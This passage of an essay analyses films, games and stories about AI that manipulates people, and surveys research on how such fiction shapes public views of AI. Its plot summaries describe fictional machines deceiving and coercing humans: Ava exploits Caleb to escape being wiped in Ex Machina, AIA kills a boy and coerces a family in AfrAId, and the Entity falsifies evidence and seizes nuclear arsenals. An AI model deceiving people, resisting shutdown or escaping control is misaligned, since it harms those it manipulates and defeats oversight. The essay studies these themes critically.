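In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), by contrast, a man comes to depend on a machine that has no plan to hurt him. Theodore, who is getting divorced, writes personal letters on behalf of strangers. He buys an operating system that asks him a couple of questions, one about his mother, and names itself Samantha. She reads and sorts his email, laughs at his jokes, stays up talking with him, and sends his best letters to a publisher without asking him first. He is lonely, and he falls in love with her because she is attentive and good company.

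Theodore hears another view from his wife, Catherine, who tells him over lunch that he can't cope with real emotions. This bothers him enough to strain his relationship with Samantha for a while. Much later he asks Samantha how many other people she talks to. She answers honestly that she talks to 8,316 and is in love with 641 of them. Then she and the other operating systems leave for an existence where humans can't follow them.

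Theodore is badly hurt, but it is hard to say that Samantha manipulates him. She keeps things from him, yet she tells him the truth when he asks, and she seems to mean what she says. Some viewers see the film as a sad love story, others as a satire on companies that sell affection. Those who see satire have to imagine most of the company, because the film hardly shows the firm behind Samantha and never shows it using her to sell Theodore anything. The makers of real companion chatbots do have products to sell, so a user's attachment to one involves a third party that Jonze mostly leaves out.

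In *Ex Machina*, Caleb, a programmer at a search-engine company, wins a week at the remote house of the company's owner, Nathan. Nathan asks him to judge whether the robot Ava has a mind. Caleb interviews her through a glass wall, and cameras record everything.

At their first meeting Ava is curious and polite. At the next she complains that Caleb learns about her while she learns nothing about him, so he starts answering questions too. Then the power fails and the cameras stop. Ava quickly tells him that Nathan is not his friend and that he shouldn't trust anything Nathan says. When the lights return, she resumes the small talk as if nothing had happened. When Nathan later asks what she said during the power cut, Caleb lies, which leaves him and Ava sharing a secret that took her little effort to create.

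In the third session she tells Caleb that she wants to visit a busy traffic intersection to watch people. She puts on a dress and a wig that hide her machinery, suggests they go there on a date, and tells him that his face shows he is attracted to her. Later she admits that she causes the power cuts. She then reverses the test, asking Caleb questions and catching him whenever he lies, before asking what will happen to her if she fails and why anyone should have the power to switch her off.

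Nathan gives Caleb a reason to help Ava by telling him that he plans to replace her with a newer model and wipe her memories. Caleb gets Nathan drunk, takes his key card and finds recordings of earlier robots, including one who batters her arms to pieces trying to get out. He secretly changes the security program so that a power cut will open the doors.

Nathan has been listening through a battery-powered camera. He explains that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb, the supposed examiner, to escape. He chose Caleb because he was decent, single and without family, and he more or less admits that he designed Ava's face from Caleb's pornography searches. But Caleb had already changed the program the day before. Ava gets out, kills Nathan with the help of another robot, Kyoko, and leaves Caleb locked in the house. In one of the last shots she stands at a traffic intersection, so she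 was probably telling Caleb the truth when she said she wanted to visit one.

Much of the rest of what Ava tells Caleb is also true. Nathan isn't Caleb's friend, and he does intend to wipe her mind. In Faden, Beauchamp and King's terms, Ava mixes persuasion with manipulation. She gives Caleb sound reasons to free her, but deceives him about her feelings for him and what will happen to him afterwards. A less lonely man might have freed her for those reasons alone, but he might also have made sure first that he could get out himself.

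Critics disagree about who the abuser is. In *Wired* in 2015, Angela Watercutter objected that Ava was yet another artificial woman whose power lies in her attractiveness to men. Other viewers see Nathan as a violent, abusive partner and Ava as his prisoner, who manipulates because he has left her no other way to survive. Garland has said that his sympathies lay with the robot.

Chris Weitz's film *AfrAId* (2024) puts the manipulator in an ordinary family home. Curtis, who works in marketing, agrees to try out an assistant called AIA for a client. AIA wins over the family members one by one. She makes a game of chores for the younger children and reads to them, notices that one of the boys is ill, and gives their mother, Meredith, enough free time to return to her scientific work. The teenage daughter, Iris, has a boyfriend who turns a private photograph of her into a fake pornographic video,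 which spreads around her school. AIA gets the video taken down and retaliates against the boy.

These favours are all useful, and each gives one person a private reason to keep AIA when another starts to worry. Her help then becomes more violent. She takes control of the boyfriend's car and kills him, and when the parents try to get rid of her, she turns outsiders against them. They finally give in because she can reach everything around them, so the story ends in coercion after an hour of much subtler influence.

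Given Curtis's job, AIA could represent the advertising industry, which also studies a household and offers each member something different. She could represent an abusive partner at least as well, because she makes herself indispensable, comes between family members and punishes them for trying to leave.

### Managing a whole population

Most writers who imagine a machine trying to steer a society give it control over what people see, and few have tried to show it befriending everyone.

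In the video game *Metal Gear Solid 2* (2001), a young soldier named Raiden is sent to rescue the American president from terrorists on an offshore plant. He takes orders by radio from a man he knows as the Colonel, who is actually a simulation run by an AI. The AI belongs to the Patriots, a secret group behind the American government, and has files on Raiden's training and his childhood as a soldier. His girlfriend, Rose, began as a spy for the Patriots. Raiden trusts the Colonel because a soldier expects a commanding officer to know more than he does. The whole mission turns out to be an exercise that copies an earlier crisis to test whether the right sequence of events can turn a recruit into a hero on demand.

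Near the end, the AI explains the purpose of the exercise. It argues that digital records keep every rumour and half-truth alive, and that people retreat into small groups where nobody contradicts them. The Patriots want to decide which ideas survive, and the AI describes the aim as "not to control content, but to create context". Dawkins's memes compete for time and space in people's minds. The Patriots would influence this competition without changing the memes, by choosing which ideas people meet, how often, and alongside which others, so they would hardly have to write any lies themselves.

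The idea is shrewd, but the plot shows only one soldier obeying a voice on the radio, which the AI treats as proof that the method will work on everyone. Even Raiden, the AI's only test subject, finally refuses to go on, and it coerces him into the last battle by threatening the lives of Rose and a fellow agent's child.

Many players in 2001 found the final hour baffling, but admirers have often called it prophetic since social media became central to politics. The AI claims to have no single author and to have grown out of the country's own habits and morals. That would make it closer to a culture than to a government, even though the Patriots look like a state that censors its citizens.

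In Vernor Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* (2006), the plotters are human. Intelligence officers from Europe, Japan and India investigate why, after an advertisement at a football match, sales of honeyed nougat rose among people who had earlier caught a mild virus. Somebody seems to be testing "You Gotta Believe Me" technology, in which an infection prepares the brain and a later message triggers belief or obedience. The Indian officer, Alfred Vaz, is secretly running the project. He thinks cheap weapons of mass destruction will destroy humanity unless somebody can make people behave.

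The technology is a basilisk that works because a biological infection has first removed the target's ability to refuse. Vinge also depicts a much older method, which is to promise people what they want. The plotters employ a hacker known as Rabbit, who may be an AI. Rabbit needs help from Robert Gu, a famous poet whose treatment for Alzheimer's disease has restored his mind but not his talent. Rabbit has no virus to use on Robert, but it has a good idea of what he wants. It promises to give him back his poetry, and he agrees to spy on his own family.

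The Entity, the rogue AI in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), mostly works by falsifying evidence. In the opening scene of the first film, it makes a nonexistent enemy appear on a Russian submarine's instruments. The crew reason quite well from this false information and fire a torpedo, which comes back and sinks them. In Venice, the Entity imitates the voice of Benji, a member of the hero Ethan Hunt's team, and sends Hunt the wrong way down the alleys while a friend of his dies. American intelligence staff copy their records onto paper with typewriters because they can no longer trust anything on a network. President Joe Biden watched the first film in the summer of 2023.

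The Entity also knows what particular people want. Most governments that hear of it would rather own it than destroy it, so they compete with one another and with Hunt. By the second film it has human followers inside official institutions and is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals one at a time. Its weakness is that it needs people to carry things and open doors for it. Hunt beats it with old, offline equipment and with choices that would be very unlikely under a sensible model of him.

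### "Sort by Controversial" from data to weapon

In October 2018, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published the short story "Sort by Controversial" on his blog, Slate Star Codex. The story is about "scissor statements", claims that seem so obviously true to some people and so obviously false to others that they can't forgive each other for disagreeing. The narrator works for a small online advertising company that accidentally discovers how to produce them. The method resembles real engineering, so a reader can follow it from the data to the result.

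1. The company starts with comments from Reddit, a website of many separate communities whose members vote contributions up or down. In a passage posted with an audio version of the story, Alexander (2021) puts the archive at 1.7 billion comments. A real archive of roughly that size had been public since 2015.
2. The votes supply a measure of controversy, since Reddit already lets readers sort posts by it.
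3. A programmer called Shiri trains a neural network, a program that adjusts itself until its guesses fit the examples, to predict which texts will be controversial.
4. The network then writes new texts of its own. The first ones are controversial-sounding hypothetical scenarios about American politics.
5. The staff test the program on themselves. It produces a statement about how they should design their own software, and the office falls apart.

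Alexander gives no formula for the second step, but Reddit's code was public for years. It scored each post as (U + D)^b, where U and D are the numbers of votes up and down and b is the smaller number divided by the larger. A post with 950 votes up and 50 down scores 1,000^0.053, or about 1.4. With 1,000 up and 500 down, the score is 1,500^0.5, or about 39. A post with only 20 votes each way scores 40, more than either. The score rises as the split becomes more even and, to a lesser extent, as the number of votes grows. It doesn't measure how angry the voters were or whether they spoke to each other afterwards.

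Researchers have also carried out a version of the third step. In *Something's Brewing!*, Hessel and Lee (2019) predicted which Reddit posts would split their communities, using the text and structure of the first few comments. Even a handful of comments improved the predictions. Hessel and Lee stress that a post can be controversial in one community but not in another. The fourth step was ambitious for 2018, but chatbots can now produce provocative political statements on request. The post *Real Life Sort by Controversial* consists largely of such statements from a chatbot, and the statements are familiar ones.

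An ordinary prediction becomes an irresistible weapon between steps four and five. In the scene, which Boing Boing reprints, the narrator reads Shiri the statement about their software. It seems to him a plan to combine every bad design technique in a way that nobody could ever fix. Shiri thinks it is true, and more or less what they are already doing. He assumes that her English is the problem and offends her by explaining the words "true" and "false". They go next door to two senior programmers. Blake agrees with the narrator, David agrees with Shiri, and soon all four are fighting, even though they know that the statement came from a program designed to cause controversy.

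The training data could not have taught the network to do this. The archive records votes but doesn't mark which comments ended friendships or careers, so the network has no examples of the outcome it produces. The network also learned from crowds, and a program might correctly predict that a large community will split evenly without being able to predict how Shiri will vote. In an office of a few people, everyone would often agree.

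Another problem is that searching for the text with the highest predicted score tends to lead away from anything people have written, and the predictions are least reliable there. The top-scoring sentence might be devastating, or it might be gibberish that the predictor scores too highly. Engineers could only find out by trying many sentences on real people and feeding the results back into the predictor. The company in the story doesn't do this, yet its first local test succeeds completely.

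The comments under MetaFilter's *Sort By Controversial* (2019) contain some of the best criticism of the story. One reader compares it to Langford's mock FAQ, with words in place of images. Another objects that people can have reasons for disagreeing. This reader suggests that a true scissor statement would have to be a political version of the photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold. It would have to cut across existing loyalties, and the reader couldn't imagine one that did. The photograph did divide viewers quickly, for no reason they could give, but they mostly found it funny.

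Others argue that Alexander has cause and effect backwards. His narrator comes to believe that somebody is already releasing scissor statements, and that real American disputes, such as the one over the football player Colin Kaepernick kneeling during the national anthem, are examples. A MetaFilter reader replies that Americans were already divided over racism, and that Kaepernick became a convenient symbol for both sides. Another points out that a program trained on past quarrels will produce statements that resemble them, so the resemblance is no sign of a conspiracy. One commenter finds the office scene true to life because the same thing happened when they began to point out sexism and racism at work.

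The story's defenders reply that the narrator is meant to be unreliable. He is frightened and possibly racist, and they see his eventual retreat from the world as another way of succumbing to the machine. One defender also asks why nobody in the story builds the opposite, a program that writes statements to reconcile people, since the narrator knows how the first one worked.

The criticism does not rule out a more modest version of the idea. Boing Boing reads the story as a metaphor for an "engagement-maximized political climate", in which websites profit from whatever keeps people reacting. Millions of users write ordinary sentences, and the platform repeatedly shows the most divisive ones to more people, so it does not need to write an irresistible sentence itself. Experiments on social media feeds can test this claim. The process it describes is much closer to the Patriots' control of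 context than to Shiri's program.

The term "scissors statement" has become milder with use. *Scissors statements*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with Alexander's readers, defines the term as a sentence selected to cause incendiary disagreement, because many people disagree sharply about it and care a lot. Most election campaigns use scissors statements by that definition. In a later story, *The Company Man*, a character applies the term to shrimp welfare.

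### What the persuader plots have in common

In nearly all of these plots, the machine understands its target almost perfectly. Herbie reads minds, Ava reads faces, and the Entity draws on vast amounts of data. Personalisation, which means fitting a message to facts known about its recipient, always succeeds in the important scenes. Experiments have measured how much it actually adds, but in fiction the writer decides whether it works. Ava predicts Caleb correctly because Garland wrote both characters. The exceptions are AM's surprise in the ice caverns and the Entity's defeat, which both come at the end, when the story has to end with the machine losing.

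The machines also risk very little by trying to persuade. If Caleb had reported Ava's first warning in *Ex Machina*, Nathan would have learned that she was turning his guest against him, and the plot would have needed another way to free her. A real persuader who is caught lying may lose the listener for good, and the listener may warn others. Herbie faces this risk in "Liar!", where the characters catch him by comparing what he told them with what they hear from each other, and he does not survive.

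Finally, most of the targets hear little from anyone who might persuade them otherwise. AM's victims live underground, and Nathan doesn't let Caleb phone anyone outside the house. Raiden meets people on the plant who tell him things the Colonel doesn't, but he keeps following the Colonel's orders until late in the game. In *Her*, Catherine argues with Theodore over a single lunch, while Samantha can talk to him every evening. In ordinary life, people hear from relatives, colleagues, newspapers and competing advertisers, who may all be urging them to think or do something else.

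Writers have good dramatic reasons for these choices. A film has about two hours, and an audience won't sit through a string of failed conversations before one that works. A villain who often guessed wrong would look foolish. Every sensible friend needs an actor and some dialogue, and is likely to end the story early. Writers who use the machine to represent an advertiser, a state or an abusive partner have another reason to make it strong, because they want to show how helpless people already feel against those things. A viewer who reads *AfrAId* this way may learn something about advertising or abuse, but on that reading the film's AI was written to resemble them, regardless of what real assistants can do.

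## Surveys, interviews and experiments on what audiences take from the stories

A viewer who knows that *AfrAId* is fiction can still come away a little warier of their smart speaker. Researchers have to study audiences to find out whether this happens, to how many people and for how long. Two theories guide most of that work.

### Two theories of how stories change beliefs

Cultivation theory is the claim that repeated exposure to a pattern in the media gradually shapes beliefs about the real world. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set it out in 1976, in work on television violence. They asked Americans questions such as how likely they were to be involved in violence in any given week, with one answer close to official statistics and another closer to life on television. Heavy viewers chose the television answer more often. The theory was about what thousands of hours of television had in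 common, not the effect of any one programme.

Heavy viewers differ from light viewers in many other ways, which has been a problem for the theory from the start. In 1980 the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed the same kind of data and found that people who watched no television were often more fearful than those who watched a little, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Across several decades of studies, the average correlation between viewing and the matching belief is about 0.1, so viewing accounts for roughly one per cent of the variation in that belief. Many researchers now study particular genres instead of total viewing, because a crime series and a cookery show are unlikely to affect beliefs in the same way.

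Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, and it is thought to reduce the audience's resistance to what the story implies. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments with a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping mall. The most absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in the story and agreed more with its implications, for example that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made little difference. Green and Brock's explanation for the greater agreement is that people picturing a scene have less attention left for raising objections. Another possible explanation is that people who already fear psychiatric patients are more easily absorbed in such a story.

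In 2008, Helena Bilandzic and Rick Busselle connected cultivation, which takes years, with transportation, which takes an evening. They proposed that each absorbing story adds a little to the long-term pattern, and that the pleasure of being absorbed brings the viewer back for more of the same. In their experiments, absorption predicted attitudes that fitted the genre in some cases but not in others.

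Cultivation theory implies that someone who sees computers enslave people in film after film will slowly come to think it more likely. But this effect depends on a consistent pattern across stories, and science fiction also includes Data, the likeable android of *Star Trek*, and Jarvis, the helpful assistant in the Marvel films.

### Surveys of viewers

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied whether films about killer robots turn Americans against real autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They published the study in 2018 and summarised it on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the questions about films first, so they had killer robots fresh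 in mind when they were asked about weapons. The other half answered the questions about weapons first.

Neither the reminder nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference across the whole sample. That second result fits an earlier survey in which Carpenter found that the name of the campaign to ban the weapons did not affect support for it. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased opposition further among the most devoted viewers. When Young and Carpenter asked people for reasons in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections.

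Young and Carpenter conclude that most of the public fears these weapons because of the weapons themselves. That is plausible, but the experiment can't fully establish it. It randomly assigned who got the reminder, but not who was a science fiction fan, so the fans may have disliked the weapons for some other reason. The reminder also tests only whether bringing the films to mind changes people's answers. If twenty years of *Terminator* jokes had already shaped everyone's opinion, both halves of the sample would have given the same answers, and the films would have seemed to have no effect.

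For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same people twice, which gives better evidence about cause than a single survey. A polling organisation questioned 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Each time, three questions about developing, funding and banning AI measured support for AI on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

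Brewer and colleagues found no overall relationship between watching science fiction and supporting AI, though later papers sometimes cite the study as showing that science fiction viewers support AI. Each step up the viewing scale went with a change in support of 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Support rose by 0.10 points with each step up the scale for following technology news.

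Viewing mattered only in combination with other habits. In the fuller analysis, the expected change in support for each extra step of viewing is

0.02 + 0.06N − 0.09T,

where N is how often the person follows technology news and T is how often they talk about technology, each from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). For someone who follows the news daily but never talks about it, each step of viewing adds 0.20, or 0.6 points between the lightest and heaviest viewers. For someone who talks about technology every day but ignores the news, each step takes off 0.25, or 0.75 points altogether. If a person does both every day, the two nearly cancel.

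Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, mostly favourable to AI in 2020, made friendly machines look plausible and hostile ones exaggerated. Conversation may have worked the other way because a murderous computer is more fun to talk about than a helpful one. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody recorded which films people had watched or what they said about them. The effects are also small. Adding all three combinations of news, viewing and talk to the analysis raised the share of variation in attitudes it explained from 48.5 to 49.3 per cent.

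In the first round, respondents also wrote down the first thing that came to mind when they thought of AI. Almost half wrote something general such as "robots" or "computers". Thirteen per cent mentioned a danger, and 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator*, which 35 people named. Frequent viewers were more likely to name a film or series, but no more likely to mention a danger. The 260 people who mentioned a danger most often wrote that AI would take over or end the world, followed by surveillance and lost jobs. Manipulation was not among the common answers. But this round took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released, when few respondents could have had a real conversation with a machine.

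### Why viewing can go with support

In February 2024 the survey firm Qualtrics questioned 1,015 American adults for a study of mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet habitable), neither of which exists. Respondents reported how often they watched science fiction, from 0 to 3, and how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt while watching. They also rated their support for each technology from 0 to 4 and its likelihood from 0 to 3. Each figure below is the change in a rating associated with a one-step increase in science fiction viewing or in following science news, after controlling for age, sex, education, income, politics, religion and total viewing.

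| | Support for uploading | Support for terraforming | Uploading seems likely | Terraforming seems likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction viewing, in total | 0.31 | 0.16 | not significant | 0.08 |
| The part that runs through immersion | not significant | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Following science news | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On these figures, a person who watches science fiction nearly every day would score about 0.9 points higher on support for mind uploading than one who hardly watches any. That is a large gap on a five-point scale, and its direction is surprising because some of the best-known stories about uploading are horrible. In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", for example, a man keeps copies of people's minds as captive servants. Immersion seems to account for nearly all of the link between viewing and support for terraforming but hardly any of the link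 with support for uploading, and the survey can't show why.

The simplest explanation for viewers' enthusiasm is that people who already like gadgets and space travel choose to watch science fiction. A survey that questions people only once can't rule this out.

Even frightening films might also create support for a technology by making it look possible and exciting. David Kirby, who studies science in the cinema, has argued that *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) did this for virtual reality, helping to create enthusiasm for developing it. In the film, a scientist uses virtual reality and drugs on a gardener with a learning disability, who becomes brilliant, then murderous.

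People can also support AI and fear it at the same time. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI programs that make pictures. Those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art and also more inclined to believe that it would take people's jobs. A survey that measured only support for AI would miss this belief about jobs.

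### Film titles as shorthand

Surveys show who holds which opinion, but interviews are better for finding out how people use films to think about AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. They interviewed 30 in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 30 in 2024 and 2025. None of the students studied science or engineering or worked in computing, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

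The students found bad futures far easier to describe than good ones. They talked about wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better hospitals, less housework and smart homes barely different from those already on sale. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap". They think science fiction is largely responsible, because it supplies ready-made plots about disaster but very few about a good society.

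About a third of the students gave a story's title instead of a description. When asked for a negative future, one answered "Like the Matrix!" and expected the interviewer to understand. Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." A survey that measures how much science fiction people watch would count that student as unexposed, which may be one reason such surveys find so little influence.

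Six of the students thought science fiction entirely unrealistic and two thought it highly realistic. Most of the others thought the films exaggerated a real problem, so they dismissed the plot but expected a milder version of it. They usually placed the worst scenarios one or two hundred years away. A few reacted against the gloom and became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. They add that people may dismiss a real problem because it sounds like a film.

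By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they drew more on that experience and less on films. They also talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought the new systems made the old films look silly, while others thought the films might have been partly right, given how well a chatbot could already talk.

Interviews with 60 students in one city can show that people think in these ways, but not how common each way is. The cause of the imagination gap is also less certain than the gap itself. Good futures may be harder to describe in any field, because a disaster is an event with a beginning and an end, whereas a good society is mostly people getting on with their lives. One student made much the same point about drama. Without similar interviews about fields such as medicine or farming, it is hard to tell how much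 of the gap comes from science fiction.

### Experiments with films, pictures and warnings

Experiments avoid the problem of fans choosing their own films, because the researchers decide who sees what. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, reports an experiment with complete films, which is rare because it takes a lot of time. The researchers randomly assigned students to watch either *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory gets a robot carer, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. The results come from 56 students, who filled in questionnaires straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

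The robot film gave its viewers a clearer idea of what a care robot is and does. They scored one point higher on a five-point scale than those who saw the other film, and 0.97 points higher two weeks later. But the two groups' willingness to use such a robot differed by just 0.16 points immediately and 0.12 later, both well within the range of chance.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect on willingness, in three steps:

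1. Seeing the robot film raised clarity by 1.00 points.
2. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more agreement that care robots fitted the student's own principles.
3. Each extra point of that agreement went with 0.79 points more willingness to use one.

Multiplying the three gives 0.30, and the two-week figures give 0.32. Both are statistically significant, but only the first step comes from random assignment. The second and third are correlations between answers in the same questionnaire, and they may exist simply because a student who likes the idea of care robots gives favourable answers throughout. Appel and colleagues allow that a clearer picture of the robot may also have put some viewers off, which would cancel out any gain. They also point out that a study of this size could easily miss a modest overall effect.

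The two audiences were about equally absorbed in their films, with average scores of 5.18 and 5.21 out of 7, and the more absorbed viewers did not respond differently from the rest. The experiment shows that a film can leave viewers with a clear and fairly lasting idea of a machine, but it gives no sign that absorption caused this.

Fiction can also give readers false ideas. Appel and colleagues summarise research in which people read stories containing correct and incorrect information, then take a quiz about the real world. In experiments that Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger published in 2003, readers gave some of the stories' errors as answers. David Rapp and colleagues later put the information into fantasy settings and found that readers still used it, though less than when the story seemed ordinary. A strange setting apparently helps people keep the story partly separate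 from what they know.

That matters for stories about attacks on the mind, because many of them support an impossible event with what sounds like a background fact. A reader may reject the killer image in "Blit" yet remember, wrongly, that Gödel proved some thoughts can crash a brain. This is a prediction from the quiz experiments, which used much more ordinary facts. A wrong answer in a quiz also doesn't show that the reader is afraid.

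Two other studies suggest that the effects of fiction can be hard to predict. Martina Mara and Markus Appel found in 2015 that a robot seemed less eerie to people who had read a short story about it than to people who had read a factual leaflet. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. There was no sign that they reduced trust in politics, the effect critics of the genre usually expect. Researchers who ask only whether a film about AI makes people afraid of AI could therefore miss its main effect.

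A picture from a film has much less effect than people tend to assume. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within a survey of 1,936 Americans. The panel study later drew its participants from the same survey, so the two samples are not independent. Everyone read a definition of AI, and some also read a sentence about its benefits, a sentence about its dangers, or both. The text was accompanied by pictures of home assistants, pictures of friendly real robots, pictures of hostile AI from films (the Terminator, the Skynet logo and Marvel's Ultron), or no picture.

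The menacing pictures had no reliable effect on their own, but the text had a small one. People who read about benefits averaged 2.59 out of 4 for support, compared with 2.41 for those who read about dangers. The pictures mattered only in combination with the text. Text about dangers with pictures of film villains produced the lowest average, 2.22, and text about benefits with pictures of home assistants produced the highest, 2.70. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a picture of Ultron influences what people think about AI only when the text beside it gives them a cue. Editors who illustrate a story about AI with a Terminator may therefore do little harm if the text is calm and somewhat more if it is alarming. But participants saw the pictures only briefly during a questionnaire, and repeated exposure could have a different effect.

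A longer, explicit warning does change opinions, at least for an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", affects readers' opinions. Over 700 Americans read seven or eight pages about chatbots or recommendation systems, written with or without such language. Their opinions changed by about the same amount either way. To check that a single session could change opinions at all, the researchers had another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles on catastrophic dangers and major harms from AI.

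Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if opinions changed with how probable they are if they did not. After the Doomsday packet, the factor for a more negative view of AI's effect on society was 147,324, which is overwhelming evidence of a change. The factor for lower confidence in safety testing was about 37, which is also strong evidence. The evidence on whether readers became more afraid that humans will lose control of AI was inconclusive, which is odd, since an uncontrollable machine is such a well-known danger. Views on whether AI will replace human workers showed little or no change. These readers also seemed to describe a chatbot in more human terms afterwards, but the factor was only 2.7, which is weak evidence by the usual standard.

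The Doomsday articles were non-fiction, so the result shows how changeable opinions are, but not how a film would affect them. Readers may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The questions about testing and control also differed before and after the reading, which could account for some of the change. The researchers did not ask the readers again a week later.

### Stories about minds and stories about robots

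None of these studies separates stories about machines that attack the mind from other stories about robots and AI. A question about how often people watch science fiction does not distinguish fans of *Her* from fans of *The Terminator*. Young and Carpenter asked about killer robots, and Bingaman and colleagues used pictures of machines known for shooting people and destroying cities. None of them measured how stories about attacks on the mind affect public belief, so any claim about that effect is an inference from research on related themes.

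*Robot & Frank* does show a machine manipulating a person. The robot tells Frank that if he doesn't look after himself, it will have failed and its owners will wipe its memory. Later it admits that it said this to make him eat properly and that it doesn't care about its memory. The guilt trip is for Frank's own good, much like the doctor's in Faden, Beauchamp and King's example. The questionnaires asked about chores and care, so they don't show whether the students noticed the manipulation or minded it.

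The Budapest interviews offer a few hints about what students take from these stories. Their examples of a bad future included *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, which both feature machines that deceive or capture minds. *Her* was one of only three titles that Vicsek and Pinter recorded as positive, even though it is about a man who becomes dependent on a machine. One student, interviewed in 2021, described films in which people bond emotionally with a robot that then causes trouble, and said she couldn't imagine feeling such a bond herself.

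If viewers generally disbelieve a plot but accept a milder version of it, someone who laughs at the Thronglets' broadcast might still expect an app to be addictive or a chatbot to be a little too persuasive. That expectation could just as easily come from the news or from owning a phone. Researchers could easily test the films' effect directly by showing one group *AfrAId* and another a film in which the robots rely on force, then asking both groups two weeks later how easily they think an AI system could change a person's mind.

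### Who people think is vulnerable

Many people say they are worried when pollsters ask about specific kinds of influence. In August 2025 a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults found that 77 per cent were concerned that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, and about two-thirds were concerned that people would give up human relationships for AI companions. These concerns roughly match the second and third routes in the stories, a message that spreads and a machine that gets close to one person. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 76 per cent of American adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but 53 per cent had little or no confidence that they could.

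These figures don't show that people think of manipulation without being prompted. People can easily agree that something is worrying when a pollster mentions it, and the Americans who wrote down their own first thoughts about AI in 2020 rarely mentioned manipulation. Fake videos and chatbots had become common by 2025, so the worry may also have grown for reasons unrelated to fiction.

The Reuters/Ipsos questions also cover society, so a respondent could be worried only about other people. Research on other media suggests that many would be. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the "third-person effect", the tendency to think that a message will influence other people more than oneself. Dozens of studies have since found it for advertising, political propaganda, pornography and violent television, and in 2023 Saifuddin Ahmed reported it for deepfakes, which are realistic fake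 videos and recordings made with AI. The effect is usually largest for messages that people would be ashamed to be influenced by. It shrinks, and may reverse, for messages that seem sensible to heed, such as health warnings.

Some of those people may be right about themselves, since people differ in gullibility. But they can't all be less gullible than average, and a typical respondent who rates everyone else as more vulnerable is probably overestimating his own resistance or underestimating other people's. Underestimating others could inflate the concern recorded in polls on AI manipulation, and overconfidence could leave people unprepared for attempts to manipulate them.

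Only eight of the 60 Budapest students said that science fiction had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had brought it up unprompted. Vicsek and Pinter take this as a sign that people may draw on the films without realising it. But mentioning a film doesn't mean believing it, and some students brought up *The Terminator* only to say that nothing like it would happen.

Davison was also interested in how people act when they expect others to be influenced. He began his paper with a story he had heard from a historian about the Second World War. Japanese planes dropped leaflets over an American unit of Black soldiers and white officers on Iwo Jima. The Japanese wrote that this was a white man's war and urged the soldiers to surrender or desert. The Americans withdrew the unit the next day. The historian could find no evidence that the leaflets had changed any soldier's mind, and Davison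 suspected that they had influenced only the officers, who were afraid of what their men might do.

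## How politicians and AI researchers have used the stories

A film that changes few minds can still matter if a president watches it. Politicians and AI researchers have left records of stories they watched, argued about and sometimes wrote. These records show that a story reached someone influential, and occasionally what that person did next. It is usually much harder to tell whether they would have done it anyway.

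### Two films at Camp David

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report published that morning, quoted Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff. Reed had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David. The film is about a rogue AI called the Entity. Reed said that if Biden hadn't been worried about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in it.

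Some editors claimed in headlines that the film had prompted the order. Reed didn't claim that, and the rest of the report makes it unlikely. Biden was already discussing AI with civil society groups in San Francisco in June 2023, a month before the film opened. His Cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard that three seconds of recorded speech are enough to clone a voice. Boak and O'Brien trace his interest in labelling to such fakes and to his worry that scammers would phone older Americans in a relative's voice.

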